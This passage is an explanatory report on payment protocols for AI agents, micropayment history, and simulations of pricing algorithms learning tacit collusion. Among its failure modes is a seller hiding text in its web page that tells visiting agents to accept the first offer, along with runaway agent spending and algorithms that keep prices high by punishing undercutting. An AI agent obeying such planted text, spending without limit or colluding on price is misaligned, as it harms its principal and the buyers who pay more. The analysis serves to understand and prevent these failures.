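# What goes wrong when AI agents trade services with each other for money

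## How software agents pay each other, and which failures are at issue

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to choose and carry out actions for a person or firm, called its principal. Some agents now spend their principals' money, paying other software for data, computing time or finished work, often less than a dollar at a time. The seller may be an agent too. Since 2025, payment companies and AI developers have built several systems for these purchases. When many agents buy and sell through them, sellers' agents could collude on price, cheap spam requests could overwhelm a service, an agent could keep spending long after its principal would have stopped it, and one side's agent could exploit the other's.

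### One purchase, step by step

Suppose an agent is preparing a market report and needs one figure from a paid data service. It sends the service an ordinary web request, and the server replies with the numeric code 402, "Payment Required". Every web server reply carries such a code, such as the familiar 404 for a missing page. According to MDN's *402 Payment Required*, an entry in a standard reference for web developers, the code was meant for digital cash and micropayments and then left "reserved for future use". The cryptocurrency company Coinbase used it in x402, a protocol in which the server's 402 reply contains a price and the buyer's software pays immediately.

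The price arrives in a form that software can read. In the x402 specification's worked example, the seller asks for 10,000 units of USDC, a stablecoin (a digital token meant to keep the value of one US dollar). Each token divides into a million units, so the price is one cent. The quote also includes the account to pay, the blockchain to use (a shared public ledger that many computers maintain), and a time limit of 60 seconds.

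The agent's software now signs a payment authorization with its wallet's secret key, but no money moves yet. The authorization specifies the payer, the recipient, the amount, and the start and end of the period when the transfer is valid, which lasts 65 seconds in the example. It also contains a random number that works only once, so nobody can use the same authorization twice. The signature covers one transfer of a set amount and, according to Fireblocks' *x402 concepts*, gives no ongoing permission to take money from the wallet.

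The agent repeats its request with the signed authorization attached. The seller can check and collect the payment itself, but x402's *Facilitator*, a page of the protocol's documentation, recommends leaving that to a facilitator, a company that checks the payment, submits it to the blockchain and pays the network fee. The facilitator confirms that the signature is genuine, the wallet holds enough money, the amount and terms match the quote, and the authorization has not expired. It also simulates the transfer to see whether it would go through. If everything passes, the seller's server does the work, here looking up the figure, before the facilitator submits the transfer. Once the blockchain records the transfer (a completed transfer is called a settlement), the server sends the data and the payment details.

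Each exchange involves a buyer, a seller and a facilitator. The buyer is an agent acting for a principal, who takes no part in the exchange. Hodge (2026), in *Who's Actually Paying?*, an analysis for the blockchain investigation firm TRM Labs, points out that the agent signs the payment and the facilitator submits it with no human review in between. The messages identify the payer only by a wallet address and do not record what the principal wanted or how much the agent has already spent that day.

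The order of the steps also exposes both sides to losses. The buyer pays before it sees the data, and the facilitator does not check whether the data are any good. The seller produces the data before the payment goes through. If the buyer empties its wallet in the meantime, the seller can withhold the data but has still borne the cost of producing them.

### Cards and signed purchase authorizations

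Paying by card changes how the money moves more than it changes the messages between buyer and seller. Under the Machine Payments Protocol (MPP), which the payment processor Stripe wrote with the blockchain company Tempo, the buyer's software still requests a resource, receives a 402 reply (the "challenge"), and tries again with proof of payment (the "credential"). With a card, the credential is a token that stands for the principal's card. Stripe's *Machine payments* describes each token as a grant with its own usage limit and expiry date. Stripe charges the card, and the seller receives ordinary money in its Stripe balance.

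A card payment therefore depends on an account set up beforehand. The *Delegated payment spec* from Adyen, a Dutch payment processor, describes how this works on AI shopping platforms. The shopper first enters card details on the platform, which must meet the card industry's top tier of security requirements. An x402 buyer needs only a wallet that holds tokens.

An x402 signature proves that a wallet agreed to a transfer, but not that the principal wanted the goods. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) addresses this gap by adding two signed documents to a purchase. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes a "Checkout Mandate", which fixes what the agent is buying, and a linked "Payment Mandate", which covers the payment for it. The specification provides for both mandates to serve as evidence in a dispute. If an agent that was told to buy one ticket buys ten, the principal and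 the shop can refer to them. The same version also allows purchases with no human present. According to the FIDO Alliance, an industry standards body to which Google has since donated the protocol, the agent then acts on instructions that the user authorized in advance. The evidence on runaway spending bears on how well such mandates and spending limits restrain an agent in practice.

Five systems account for most of the names a reader will meet in late 2026:

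- x402, from Coinbase, makes payment a step in a web request, usually in a stablecoin.
- MPP, from Stripe and Tempo, does much the same for cards, stablecoins and bank transfers. Visa developed its card specifications, Fortune (2026) reported.
- AP2, from Google, lets the parties verify that a user authorized an agent's purchase.
- ACP, the Agentic Commerce Protocol of OpenAI and Stripe, connects AI assistants to shops' checkouts, so that a user can buy something in the middle of a conversation.
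- Agent Pay for Machines, which Mastercard (2026) launched in June, identifies agents, enforces spending rules that their principals set, and settles very small payments across cards, bank accounts and stablecoins.

These five are partly complementary, and one purchase can easily involve two or three of them. AP2 works inside another commerce protocol and doesn't move money itself. Stripe accepts payments over both MPP and x402. Coinbase's *How it works* describes x402 as a handshake that does not prescribe any one way of moving money. *AI agents are shopping like never before* (Roberts, 2026) reported that Mastercard built its own tool on x402.

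### The price of a one-cent payment

Most of these systems exist because card fees make very small payments impractical. Stripe's *Pricing built for any business model* lists card fees starting at 2.9% plus 30 cents per successful charge. On a one-cent request, the seller would owe just over 30 cents, about thirty times the price. The fee equals the price at about 31 cents, and below that the seller loses money even before paying for its own computers. A micropayment is a payment, usually under a dollar, small enough that an ordinary card fee would exceed it or take a large share of it. Stripe does not accept agents' card payments below 50 cents.

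Coinbase charges sellers a tenth of a cent for each blockchain transaction that its facilitator submits, after a free monthly allowance of 1,000.

| Price of the request | Card fee (2.9% + 30¢) | Card fee as share of price | Coinbase facilitator fee as share of price |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $0.001 | 30.003¢ | about 30,000% | 100% |
| $0.01 | 30.03¢ | about 3,000% | 10% |
| $0.50 | 31.45¢ | 63% | 0.2% |
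| $1.00 | 32.9¢ | 33% | 0.1% |
| $10.00 | 59¢ | 5.9% | 0.01% |

The comparison makes the stablecoin look slightly cheaper than it is, since the facilitator's fee does not cover converting tokens into money in a bank. If a request sells for a tenth of a cent, the fee also takes up the whole price. Sellers of very cheap requests avoid this by batching payments. The buyer signs a series of vouchers, the facilitator checks them without using the blockchain, and the seller claims them together. A thousand one-cent requests then need only one deposit and one claim, which cost 0.2 cents in fees on ten dollars of sales.

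High card fees prevent faulty programs from making thousands of tiny purchases. Ten thousand one-cent purchases by card would cost about $3,000 in fees, so no seller would offer them. Through a facilitator the same purchases cost about $10 in fees, so fees don't prevent either useful or useless purchases of this size.

### Four failures, and what resembles them

Collusion needs the most care because sellers may all charge the same price whether they are colluding or competing. The benchmark is the competitive price, at which no seller could gain in a single round by changing its own price while the others kept theirs. Economists call this the one-round Nash equilibrium. A price that sellers hold above it is supracompetitive. Collusion is explicit when sellers keep prices there by communicating and agreeing, and tacit when they do so only by responding to each other's conduct.

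Whether a price is competitive or supracompetitive (above the competitive level) depends on the sellers' costs. Suppose two sellers offer the same figure to a hundred buyers, who always choose the cheaper offer and split evenly when the offers match. Prices move in steps of a tenth of a cent, and both sellers charge one cent. If each request costs 0.9 cents to serve, each seller earns a total profit of 5 cents. A seller that cut its price to 0.9 cents would win every buyer but earn nothing, and one that raised its price would lose every buyer. Neither gains by changing its price, so one cent is competitive. If each request costs 0.5 cents instead, each seller earns 25 cents, but either could earn 40 by cutting its price to 0.9 cents and winning all hundred buyers. One cent is then supracompetitive, and something must be stopping the sellers from undercutting each other.

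That something may be the expectation that a rival will answer any price cut with a deeper one, which would be tacit collusion. It may also be pricing software that nobody has updated since costs fell, which would not be collusion. An outsider who sees only the two prices cannot tell these cases apart, or tell either from the honest one. To do so, they would also need to know the sellers' costs and have some idea of how each seller would react to the other's price cut.

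Spam is bulk traffic (requests, messages, listings or transactions) that its recipients would refuse if they knew what it was, and that senders produce because sending takes so little money or effort. If a storm warning leads 50,000 agents to buy the same forecast in a minute, the weather service may be overloaded, but the traffic isn't spam, because the service would serve all of these customers if it had the capacity. It would be spam if one operator's software requested 50,000 price quotes and never bought anything, since the service would have to answer the requests and would earn nothing. The x402 sequence allows this because the first request, which returns the quote, requires no payment.

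Runaway spending is spending that continues or multiplies beyond what the principal intended because nothing stops it in time. An agent that buys a one-cent price update ten times a second through an eight-hour night spends $2,880, though no single payment would look wrong. An agent that pays $40 for a worthless report has made a bad purchase, but this is not runaway spending because the loss ends there. The safeguards inside an x402 payment do not prevent this kind of spending. The single-use number stops a seller from cashing one authorization twice, but an agent that never received its data can still sign a new authorization and pay again. The specification leaves budgets to whoever builds the buyer's software.

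Exploitation means gaining at a trading partner's expense through deception or through a weakness in how its agent decides. Hard bargaining can cost the other side just as much, but it is not exploitation. For example, a seller might open at 75 cents for a piece of data, lower its price slowly and settle at 70. That is fair if it described the data truthfully and the buyer was free to walk away. But a seller exploits buyers if it hides text in its web page instructing visiting agents to accept the first offer. A rough test is whether the seller would still have made the gain if the other side had understood what was going on and decided competently. Buyers can also exploit sellers. The x402 documentation describes a flaw on the Solana blockchain that let a dishonest buyer submit one payment several times before the network confirmed it, and so receive several resources for the price of one.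 The protocol's standard software now rejects the duplicates.

### One agent's mistake and a market-level failure

If an agent overpays for a forecast, its principal bears the loss and can fix the problem by changing the instructions, lowering the budget or switching to a better agent. A market-level failure, by contrast, either arises from the conduct of many agents together or harms people outside the transaction. Collusion is a market-level failure by definition, since it takes at least two sellers and the buyers bear the cost. Spam usually is too, because it delays honest customers in the same queue. Runaway spending and exploitation, however, often begin as a loss to a single principal.

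These failures can spread, though, most likely through shared software. Suppose 10,000 agents each have a 1% chance on any given day of falling into a spending loop. If their faults are independent, about 100 agents fail each day, rarely many more or fewer, and sellers and payment companies can plan for that. If all 10,000 use the same language model and the same trigger sets them off, the average is still 100 a day, but on most days none fail, and about one day in a hundred they all fail at once. A trick that fools one of them may also fool the rest. Agents can also hire other agents, so one faulty instruction can cause several principals down the chain to spend money.

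Even thorough testing of a single agent will miss many of these failures. A selling agent that matches its rivals' prices may look sensible, even cautious, when a tester examines it alone. Whether a market full of such agents keeps prices high depends on how they respond to each other.

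## Why micropayments failed with human buyers, and whether software buyers change that

Engineers have been building systems for one-cent purchases since the mid-1990s, and in the early years many people expected such payments to finance the web. According to *MilliCent* (2021), a blog history of one of these systems, the web-design expert Jakob Nielsen predicted that most sites without ordinary product sales would switch to micropayments in less than two years, but they did not. Three critics, Nick Szabo, Clay Shirky and Andrew Odlyzko, argued that low fees alone would never make micropayments succeed, because the obstacles were how people buy and how sellers set prices.

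### The effort of deciding

Deciding whether an item is worth its price takes effort, even when the payment itself carries no fee. Szabo, a computer scientist, made this point in 1996 in *The Mental Accounting Barrier to Micropayments*, using the example of electricity bills. Some bills record consumption to a tenth of a kilowatt-hour, yet few customers work out which appliances are worth what they cost to run, because the savings would not justify the effort. Similarly, if a reader whose time is worth $18 an hour spends ten seconds deciding whether to buy a one-cent article, that time is worth five cents, which brings the article's total cost to six cents.

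In his longer 1999 paper, *Micropayments and Mental Transaction Costs*, Szabo assumes that payment technology costs nothing and asks what still deters buyers. One deterrent is that buyers are unsure of their own income and future wants, so a small purchase today may use up money for something they will want more. Buyers also cannot fully observe what they are buying. A reader who pays per click, for example, pays before seeing the page. Even a buyer who has a steady income and knows the product has to weigh it against everything else the money could buy.

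Shirky, who taught at New York University, turned this into a general objection in *The Case Against Micropayments*, an essay of December 2000. He argued that a purchase cannot be both important enough to need a decision and so cheap that the decision is automatic. He explained the failure of micropayments in three words, "Users hate them". *In Online World, Pocket Change Is Not Easily Spent* (Mitchell, 2007) reports that people still cited that line whenever anyone tried to revive the idea. *Shamefacedly conceded* reproduces a passage in which Shirky says he thought only sellers with monopoly control could impose such payments, because under competition buyers prefer predictable prices.

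Szabo also noted that a bill summarizing many tiny charges can hide false ones, while a complete list is too long to read. Suppose a seller adds a tenth of a cent to each of a customer's 10,000 purchases. The customer loses $10, which is too little to justify an afternoon of checking, but a seller that does this to 50,000 customers takes $500,000.

### Flat rates and bundles

Many people will pay extra to avoid metered pricing. Odlyzko (2003), in *The case against micropayments*, traces this finding to local telephone pricing about a century earlier. He describes a customer of the internet provider AOL who complained that its hourly rate cheated her. When AOL's chief executive checked her usage, he found that a flat rate of $19.95 a month would cost her more. She told him she didn't care. AOL switched to flat rates in the fall of 1996, and the average subscriber's time online tripled over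 the next year. Some of that rise probably came from the growth of the web, but Odlyzko's rule of thumb is that ending metered pricing raises usage by 50 to 200 percent.

Institutions also disliked paying per use. When the scientific publisher Elsevier experimented with charging by the article in the 1990s, it concluded that this discouraged use and made customers worry about exceeding their budgets.

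Sellers also have reason to avoid pricing each item, because bundles often earn more. Suppose one company sells two services that cost nothing extra to deliver. One buyer values them at $8 and $2, the other at $2 and $8. The best separate price is $8 for each service, which sells each one once and earns $16. At $2 each, both buyers would take both services, but the company would earn only $8. A bundle priced at $10 sells to both buyers and earns $20, because they value each service differently but the pair equally. If one buyer valued both services at $8 and the other valued both at $2, bundling would gain the company nothing.

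A seller can sometimes earn more by offering single items alongside a bundle. If a third buyer would pay $9 for the first service and nothing for the second, the seller earns at most $24 from separate prices and at most $27 from a bundle alone, priced at $9. The seller earns $29 by charging $10 for the bundle and $9 for the first service by itself. Odlyzko notes that such mixed pricing usually beats a bundle alone, and that single items then cost more than they would if bundling were impossible. In this example, the first service costs $9 rather than $8.

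### What happened to the schemes

In 1995, Digital Equipment Corporation's research laboratory described Millicent, a system it had designed to make each payment as cheap as possible. Users made occasional larger transfers to a broker and received digital tokens, called scrip, to spend at online shops. Mark Manasse argued in *The Millicent Protocols for Electronic Commerce* that systems relying on digital signatures could handle only about a dozen transactions a second per computer, which kept their fees high. ITWeb's *Web surfers cash in on free Internet shopping trial* (1998) reported that Digital opened a free public trial in July 1998 and gave users scrip to spend. According to *Micropayments and the Future of the Web*, neither Millicent nor the rival systems on trial made money on their pilots, and the pioneer DigiCash filed for bankruptcy that November. InternetNews' *Japan Opens First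 MilliCent E-Commerce Site* reported that Millicent's first commercial use was in a Japanese online mall, with payments as small as a tenth of a yen.

Two MIT professors founded Peppercoin in late 2001. The company launched a separate micropayment service in December 2003, but the market response was disappointing, according to the payments analyst Russ Jones. Peppercoin soon dropped the service and turned to ordinary cards, combining several small purchases into one charge so that merchants paid fewer fees. Peppercoin (2005) announced $8 million in new funding for this business. Two years later the company sold itself to a maker of loyalty-program software. American Banker's *Peppercoin Sold to Oregon Loyalty Software Vendor* reported the sale but not the price.

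Coil, which started in 2018, spared readers from deciding whether to pay for each page. Its members paid for a subscription, and their browsers streamed tiny payments to the sites they visited. One publisher, HackerNoon, had about 5,000 posts that could earn money this way (David, 2023, *Sunsetting Our Coil Integration*). Coil closed the service on March 15, 2023. Coil (2023) said in an open letter that memberships had always been a stepping stone toward an open standard, which a foundation would now develop. That reason concerns the technology rather than demand, so the closure is weak evidence on whether removing the decision would have been enough to make micropayments work with human buyers.

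In 2015 the Winnipeg Free Press began letting readers pay 27 Canadian cents per article or $16.99 for a monthly subscription. About eight months after the full launch, 4,300 readers had bought at least one article, and they were spending about $2 a month, Nieman Lab (2016) reported. Single articles brought in $71,550 in the first year, according to Subscription Insider's *Winnipeg Free Press Reports Results One Year into Micropayment Strategy*. Nieman Lab's *In Winnipeg, micropayments aren’t generating big money* (2018) found that single-article revenue grew 64 percent in 2017 but stayed below $100,000. By then the publisher valued single sales mainly as a way to find subscribers. About 1,500 readers bought articles in one month of 2018, and he expected to convert 15 percent of them. At $16.99 a month, those 225 subscribers would pay about $46,000 a year.

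Blendle, a Dutch service that sold articles from many newspapers, became much larger and still failed to make this work. According to Nieman Lab (2023), it launched in 2014 and passed a million registered users, but by 2017 only 150,000 had ever paid for an article, and the rest had used free credits. In 2019 it had 100,000 pay-per-article customers and 60,000 subscribers, according to DutchNews.nl's *Dutch news aggregate website Blendle ditches pay-per-article service*. At €0.25 an article, the pay-per-article customers would each have had to buy 24 articles a month to bring in as much revenue as the subscribers did at €10 a month. Blendle was not making a profit and stopped selling single articles in the Netherlands that year. Its owner ended single-article sales in Germany and the United States in 2023, citing a "very limited" user base and readers' preference for unlimited access.

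These results fit the critics' arguments, but they also fit a simpler explanation. *MilliCent* points out that publishers, not readers, chose how to make money. Readers disliked both advertisements and micropayments, but advertising worked without their cooperation, and publishers already knew it from print and television. Processing costs are a less likely cause of the later failures, since Axios' *The micropayments mirage* (2021) judged that they no longer blocked small payments. Most of the published numbers also concern news, which readers could often get free elsewhere, so they are a weaker guide to the market for a specialist data feed with no free substitute.

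### Which obstacles remain when software buys

Software buyers might overcome the critics' objections to micropayments, because a program rather than a person would decide whether to buy. Cheaper settlement through x402 or payment channels does not overcome those objections, since the critics had already assumed that payment could be cheap.

An agent uses computation instead of human attention to make a decision. Running a language model, known as inference, costs money for each token (a word fragment) that the model reads or writes. Suppose a model costs $1 per million tokens, and an agent compares ten sellers of a figure priced at one cent by reading 2,000 tokens about each. The comparison costs two cents, which is more than any discount could save. The cost of inference can therefore set a floor under prices, much as human attention did.

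Unlike a person, an agent can make one careful decision and follow it thousands of times without getting tired or annoyed. If comparing sellers costs two cents and the agent then buys 1,000 figures from the one it chose, the comparison adds 0.002 cents to each. A reply to Shirky's *Fame vs Fortune* (2003) had already proposed automating such small decisions. Szabo expected technology to keep getting cheaper while the mental effort of a purchase stayed the same. When software makes the decision, computation replaces much of that effort, and it can get cheaper too.

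Szabo doubted that "intelligent agents" would help. He thought buyers would struggle to tell an agent what they wanted, or to know whether the agent served them or the seller. He also doubted that software could judge the quality of most products. Much of this no longer holds for language models, which accept instructions in ordinary language and can read a report and judge whether it answers a question. However, an x402 buyer must pay before seeing the report.

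It is still unclear whose interests a shopping agent will serve. *The Coasean Singularity* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025), a chapter on the economics of AI agents, distinguishes agents that users bring from agents that a shopping platform supplies. The platform's agent may have better access to the shop's data, but it may also steer purchases to benefit the platform.

Some purchases make it harder than others to state what the principal wants. Shahidi and colleagues compare selling a house, where price and speed cover most of what matters, with buying one, where dozens of features matter. By that reasoning, agents should do better at buying yesterday's copper price than at buying "useful background" on the copper industry. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) discusses a model by the economist Annie Liang that shows how badly small errors can add up. In her model, AI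 stand-ins search an unlimited pool of possible partners for the people they represent. When enough features matter, people do better by meeting just two candidates in person.

An agent does not resent metered charges as AOL's customers did, but its principal still has a budget to answer for, which was also a worry for Elsevier's customers. Szabo noted that a flat fee protects a customer who delegates purchases, because the agent cannot increase the bill by using the service more. A prepaid amount, as on a phone card, limits the customer's loss, but the agent may use it up before buying what matters most. Someone also has to check what the agent bought. A second program could read all 10,000 lines of a bill, at some cost in inference, but the principal would then have to trust that program too.

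Flat rates become riskier for sellers when the buyers are agents. A human subscriber has limited time to spend online, while an agent can send requests all night. If each request costs the seller something, unlimited use at a fixed price could be ruinous. Shahidi and colleagues point to an existing response from Cloudflare, a company that manages website traffic, whose "pay-per-crawl" feature lets site owners charge agents for visiting their pages.

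Delivery costs also weaken the case for bundling. In the two-buyer example, suppose each delivery costs the company *c* dollars. Separate sales involve two deliveries and earn 16 − 2*c*, while the bundle involves four and earns 20 − 4*c*. The bundle earns more only while *c* is below $2. Above that, some buyers receive services they value at less than the cost of delivery. Bundling should therefore remain profitable for stored data, which costs almost nothing to copy, but less often for services that do fresh computation for each request. Bundling also requires one company to sell both services, or an intermediary to combine offers from several companies.

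If micropayments failed mainly because publishers preferred advertising, the biggest change may be that software buyers make advertising less profitable. Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to be much less swayed than people by advertisements that carry little information. A website visited mostly by agents would then pay to serve them but earn little from advertising, so charging for access would look more attractive.

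Together, these changes favor micropayments for occasional purchases from many different sellers, where the agent can easily check the result and each request costs the seller money. An agent that relies on one service every day will often do better with a subscription, and so will the seller if requests are cheap to serve. Payment records are needed to determine how many purchases of each kind agents make.

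### Cheaper search and its side effects

Economists' case for agent markets goes beyond small payments. In 1937 Ronald Coase argued that using a market has costs, such as those of finding prices, negotiating, writing contracts and checking that the other side complies. Companies do many things in-house to avoid these costs. Shahidi and colleagues observe that agents may be able to do these tasks very cheaply. A firm that now employs its own translators, for example, might instead have an agent find and hire a specialist service for each document. Agents can also bargain with many sellers at once and for longer, because computing power limits them more than time does.

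Hadfield and Koh expect agents that research products and compare prices to bring markets closer to the frictionless ones of economic theory, though agents will sometimes misread what their principals want. Prices in a large market will still reflect what people want if these mistakes are independent and average out to zero, but they may not if many agents share a bias toward certain marketplaces or a third party manipulates their choices. Both chapters rely on theory and scattered early evidence, and neither measures how large the savings will be.

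Making search easier for buyers can also raise sellers' costs. Suppose 1,000 buyers each want one item and 100 sellers offer it. If each buyer asks three sellers for a quote, the sellers answer 3,000 requests. If buyers use agents that ask all 100, the sellers answer 100,000 requests and still make only 1,000 sales. At a tenth of a cent per quote, the cost of quoting rises from 0.3 cents to 10 cents per sale, which is too much for a one-cent item. Shahidi and colleagues call this kind of effect congestion. Their example is hiring, where AI-written applications can flood employers and make it harder to find the right candidate.

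They also expect sellers to respond by making prices harder to compare. Price differences between sellers largely survived the internet, though many economists had predicted it would eliminate them. A data seller could advertise a figure for one cent, charge separately for its date and source, and describe those charges in several pages of terms. If reading the terms took an agent another 20,000 tokens at the price assumed earlier, it would spend two cents to check a one-cent offer. A sensible agent might skip the terms, and the seller could then raise the extra charges without losing the agent's business.

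## How pricing algorithms can keep prices high without an agreement: models and simulations

Sellers can also keep prices high when every price is visible. In the earlier example with costs of half a cent, either seller could have earned more that round by undercutting the other. Economists explain this restraint with a model of repeated pricing, in which a seller compares the gain from undercutting once with the profit it would lose in the resulting price war. The model doesn't show whether pricing software would reach high prices on its own, so researchers have also run the software in simulated markets.

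### When undercutting does not pay

Suppose *n* identical sellers offer the same service. Buyers choose the lowest price and divide equally when prices match. If every seller charges the monopoly price, they split a total profit of *M* per round, so each earns *M*/*n*. A seller that charges slightly less wins every buyer and earns almost *M* that round. The others see the cut and price at cost from the next round on, so nobody makes a profit again. Economists call this response a punishment, and when it is permanent, a grim trigger.

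Whether the undercut pays depends on the discount factor, *δ*, which is the value today of a dollar of profit that arrives one round later. A seller that keeps its price high can expect

*M*/*n* × (1 + *δ* + *δ*² + …) = *M* / (*n*(1 − *δ*)).

A seller that undercuts gets *M* once and then nothing. The high price therefore holds if *M* / (*n*(1 − *δ*)) is at least *M*, which means that *n*(1 − *δ*) is at most 1, or

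*δ* ≥ (*n* − 1)/*n*.

With two sellers, the threshold discount factor is 0.5. If the monopoly profit is $100 a round, each seller earns $50, and at a discount factor of 0.5 the stream 50 + 25 + 12.5 + … adds up to $100, the same amount a seller would earn by undercutting once. With five sellers, each earns only $20 a round, and that stream is worth $100 only if the discount factor is 0.8. At 0.5 it is worth $40, so any of the five would gain by cutting its price. Extra sellers make high prices harder to sustain because each seller has a smaller share of the profit to lose and a larger share to take from the others.

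Software that changes prices every minute meets this condition almost automatically. If a firm discounts future money at 10 percent a year, the discount factor for one minute is about 0.9999998, which is high enough for more than five million sellers to keep prices high. Fast repricing shortens the time in which a seller that undercuts can profit before its rivals respond. At the same 10 percent rate, one of two sellers would have to undercut unnoticed for more than seven years to earn more than it would by keeping its price high. The condition is harder to meet when the market may not last. If there is a 30 percent chance each round that the buyers leave for good, the discount factor cannot exceed 0.7, which is enough for three sellers but not for four.

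Rivals also have to notice a price cut before they can respond to it. If they notice with probability *m* each round, the threshold rises to (*n* − 1)/(*n* − 1 + *m*), which is about 0.91 for two sellers when *m* = 0.1. Collusion is harder still when sellers cannot see each other's prices and have to guess from lost sales, because a secret discount looks the same as a slow day. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a similar model and concludes that collusion requires more patience when one seller has poorer market data, since that seller cannot reliably detect a cut or credibly threaten to respond. Sellers can easily watch posted x402 prices because quotes are free, but private discounts for known customers would be harder to spot.

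None of this means that prices will be high. If each seller expects the others to price at cost, pricing at cost is the best it can do, however patient it is. The same discount factor can support the monopoly price, the competitive price and many prices in between. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) points out that repeated-game theory shows which outcomes can last, but not which one a particular learning process will reach.

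### Q-learning, step by step

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues simulated a market in which two sellers each set prices by Q-learning, a standard method for learning by trial and error. The products were similar but not identical, so a seller who charged slightly more than the other still kept some buyers. Each unit cost 1 to produce, the competitive price was about 1.47, and the monopoly price was about 1.92.

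Each seller could choose among 15 prices and remembered only the two prices from the round before, which gives 15 × 15 = 225 possible situations. For every situation and every price, the software kept an estimate of the long-run profit from charging that price, 3,375 estimates in all. In each round it went through four steps:

1. Look up the row of estimates for the two prices charged in the last round.
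2. Usually charge the price with the highest estimate in that row, but sometimes pick a price at random. These random trials, called exploration, became rarer over time.
3. Observe the profit, and find the highest estimate in the row for the new pair of prices.
4. Move the estimate for the price just charged a little way toward a target, which is the round's profit plus the discounted value of that highest estimate.

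For example, suppose the old estimate is 5, the round's profit is 0.3 and the best estimate in the next row is 5.4. With a discount factor of 0.95, the target is 0.3 + 0.95 × 5.4 = 5.43. If the software moves 15 percent of the way from the old estimate to the target, the new estimate is 5.06. The other 3,374 estimates don't change, which is why Q-learning is slow.

Nobody told the software to collude, and it knew nothing about demand or its rival's costs. The sellers could not communicate except through their prices. Calvano and his co-authors ran 1,000 sessions for each setting and normally stopped a session once neither seller's preferred price in any situation had changed for 100,000 rounds. They then measured the profit gain,

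(average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit),

which is 0 percent at competitive prices and 100 percent at monopoly prices. It came to between 70 and 90 percent across a wide range of learning settings, and to 85 percent in the setting they studied most closely. With three sellers it fell to 64 percent and with four to 56 percent. When the two products were perfect substitutes it was still above 77 percent.

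To test whether the high profits were an accident of learning, the researchers forced one seller to cut its price for a single round and recorded how the other responded. In sessions where both had settled at 1.78, the rival dropped its price to about 1.54, whether the forced cut was large or small. Prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven rounds. The cut was unprofitable in more than 95 percent of cases and reduced that seller's discounted profit by 3 to 4 percent on average. The punishment was temporary. The researchers suggest that software using a grim trigger, which punishes a price cut forever, would have become trapped in a price war as soon as one seller tried a low price at random.

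Two further results fit the repeated-pricing model. When the researchers lowered the discount factor to 0.35, the profit gain fell to 16 percent. Sellers that could not remember past prices, and so could not punish anyone, also earned little more than competitive profits.

Calvano's sellers set their prices at the same time. Timo Klein (2021) had two Q-learning sellers take turns instead. The survey *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) reports that Klein also found collusion. Taking turns may make collusion easier, however, because each seller responds to a price that its rival cannot change for a while.

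Real sellers seldom change prices together or in strict alternation. In *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating*, Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos (2026) let Q-learners reprice at random times. Collusion remained strong when each seller could see its rival's current price. When sellers knew only their rival's average price since they themselves had last repriced, profits were barely higher than with random pricing, and the researchers detected hardly any punishment. They ran only ten simulations per setting, but the result matches what the repeated-pricing model implies about monitoring. It also raises concern about x402 markets, where software can check a rival's current quote just before setting its own price.

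### The time it takes to learn

With moderate exploration, Calvano's sellers needed about 850,000 rounds on average to settle. Each round must last long enough for buyers to respond to the new price, because the seller learns from the resulting profit. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, notes that prices in a study of German petrol stations changed about once an hour, and at that pace the learning would take decades.

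Calvano and his co-authors had discussed this problem in their own paper, noting that profits start to rise long before learning ends and that firms could train the software in advance. But training against one rival was of limited use against another. When they paired sellers from different sessions, the profit gain dropped from 85 to about 20 percent, then recovered much of the loss in less than a tenth of the original training time.

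Frick tried a faster method, soft actor-critic, which uses neural networks and so adjusts its estimates for nearby prices as well as for the price just charged. Within 50,000 rounds, some pairs of algorithms reached high prices that they maintained by punishing undercutting. Undercutting for one round was unprofitable in 36 percent of the tests, and in the rest it gained the seller at most about 1 percent. But the faster method was considerably less reliable. Its average profit gain was only about 30 percent, less than the roughly 40 percent that sellers would have earned by setting prices at random.

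How serious the delay is depends on how long each round lasts. The last row of the table gives the median time sellers in Bichler and colleagues' market (described below) took to reach competitive prices when none of them calculated what they would have earned at other prices.

| Outcome | Rounds | One-hour rounds | One-minute rounds | One-second rounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Q-learners settle at high prices | 850,000 | 97 years | 1.6 years | 10 days |
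| Soft actor-critic reaches high prices in some runs | 50,000 | 5.7 years | 35 days | 14 hours |
| Simple learners reach competitive prices | 600,000 | 68 years | 1.1 years | 7 days |

A one-second round is long enough for a data service with thousands of sales a minute to learn something, but too short for one that sells ten reports a day. The last row also shows that slow learning doesn't guarantee low prices, because software can take just as long to learn to compete.

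### Sensitivity to exploration

Calvano's results held across many settings, but in all of them the algorithms eventually almost stopped exploring (trying prices at random). Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin (2023) attributed seemingly collusive prices to too little exploration. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) reports that Q-learners do not collude if they keep exploring enough. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) cites evidence that high prices fall to competitive levels when the random trials lean toward low prices.

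A firm might reasonably have its pricing software either stop trying random prices or keep trying them. Random prices cost money, which is a reason to stop once profits look good. But a seller that never tries new prices will not find out when demand changes. The software's designer therefore has some influence over whether prices end up high, even without intending to.

The number of prices an algorithm can choose from can also affect how high prices stay. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) increased that number from 15 to 100 while holding training time fixed. The average price fell from 0.64 to 0.24, on a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price. Calvano and his co-authors still found a 70 percent profit gain with 100 prices, but they measured profit rather than price and let each session run until it settled. Sellers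 paid in USDC can choose among far more prices than either simulation allowed.

### Punishment or failed learning

Researchers disagree most about why the prices stay high. One possibility is that sellers are deterring each other from undercutting, which economists would call collusion. Another is that they have failed to discover that undercutting is profitable, in which case better software would bring prices down.

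Failed learning can produce high prices in a surprisingly orderly way. Conjeaud and colleagues describe two sellers with no memory, each choosing between a high and a low price:

1. While both charge the high price, both earn well, and their estimates for that price rise.
2. One tries the low price at random and earns more. Soon both charge it, and both earn less.
3. Their estimates for the low price now fall, while the estimates for the high price stay frozen at their old level because nobody is charging it.
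4. When the low price starts to look worse than the high one, both sellers switch back at about the same time, and the cycle repeats.

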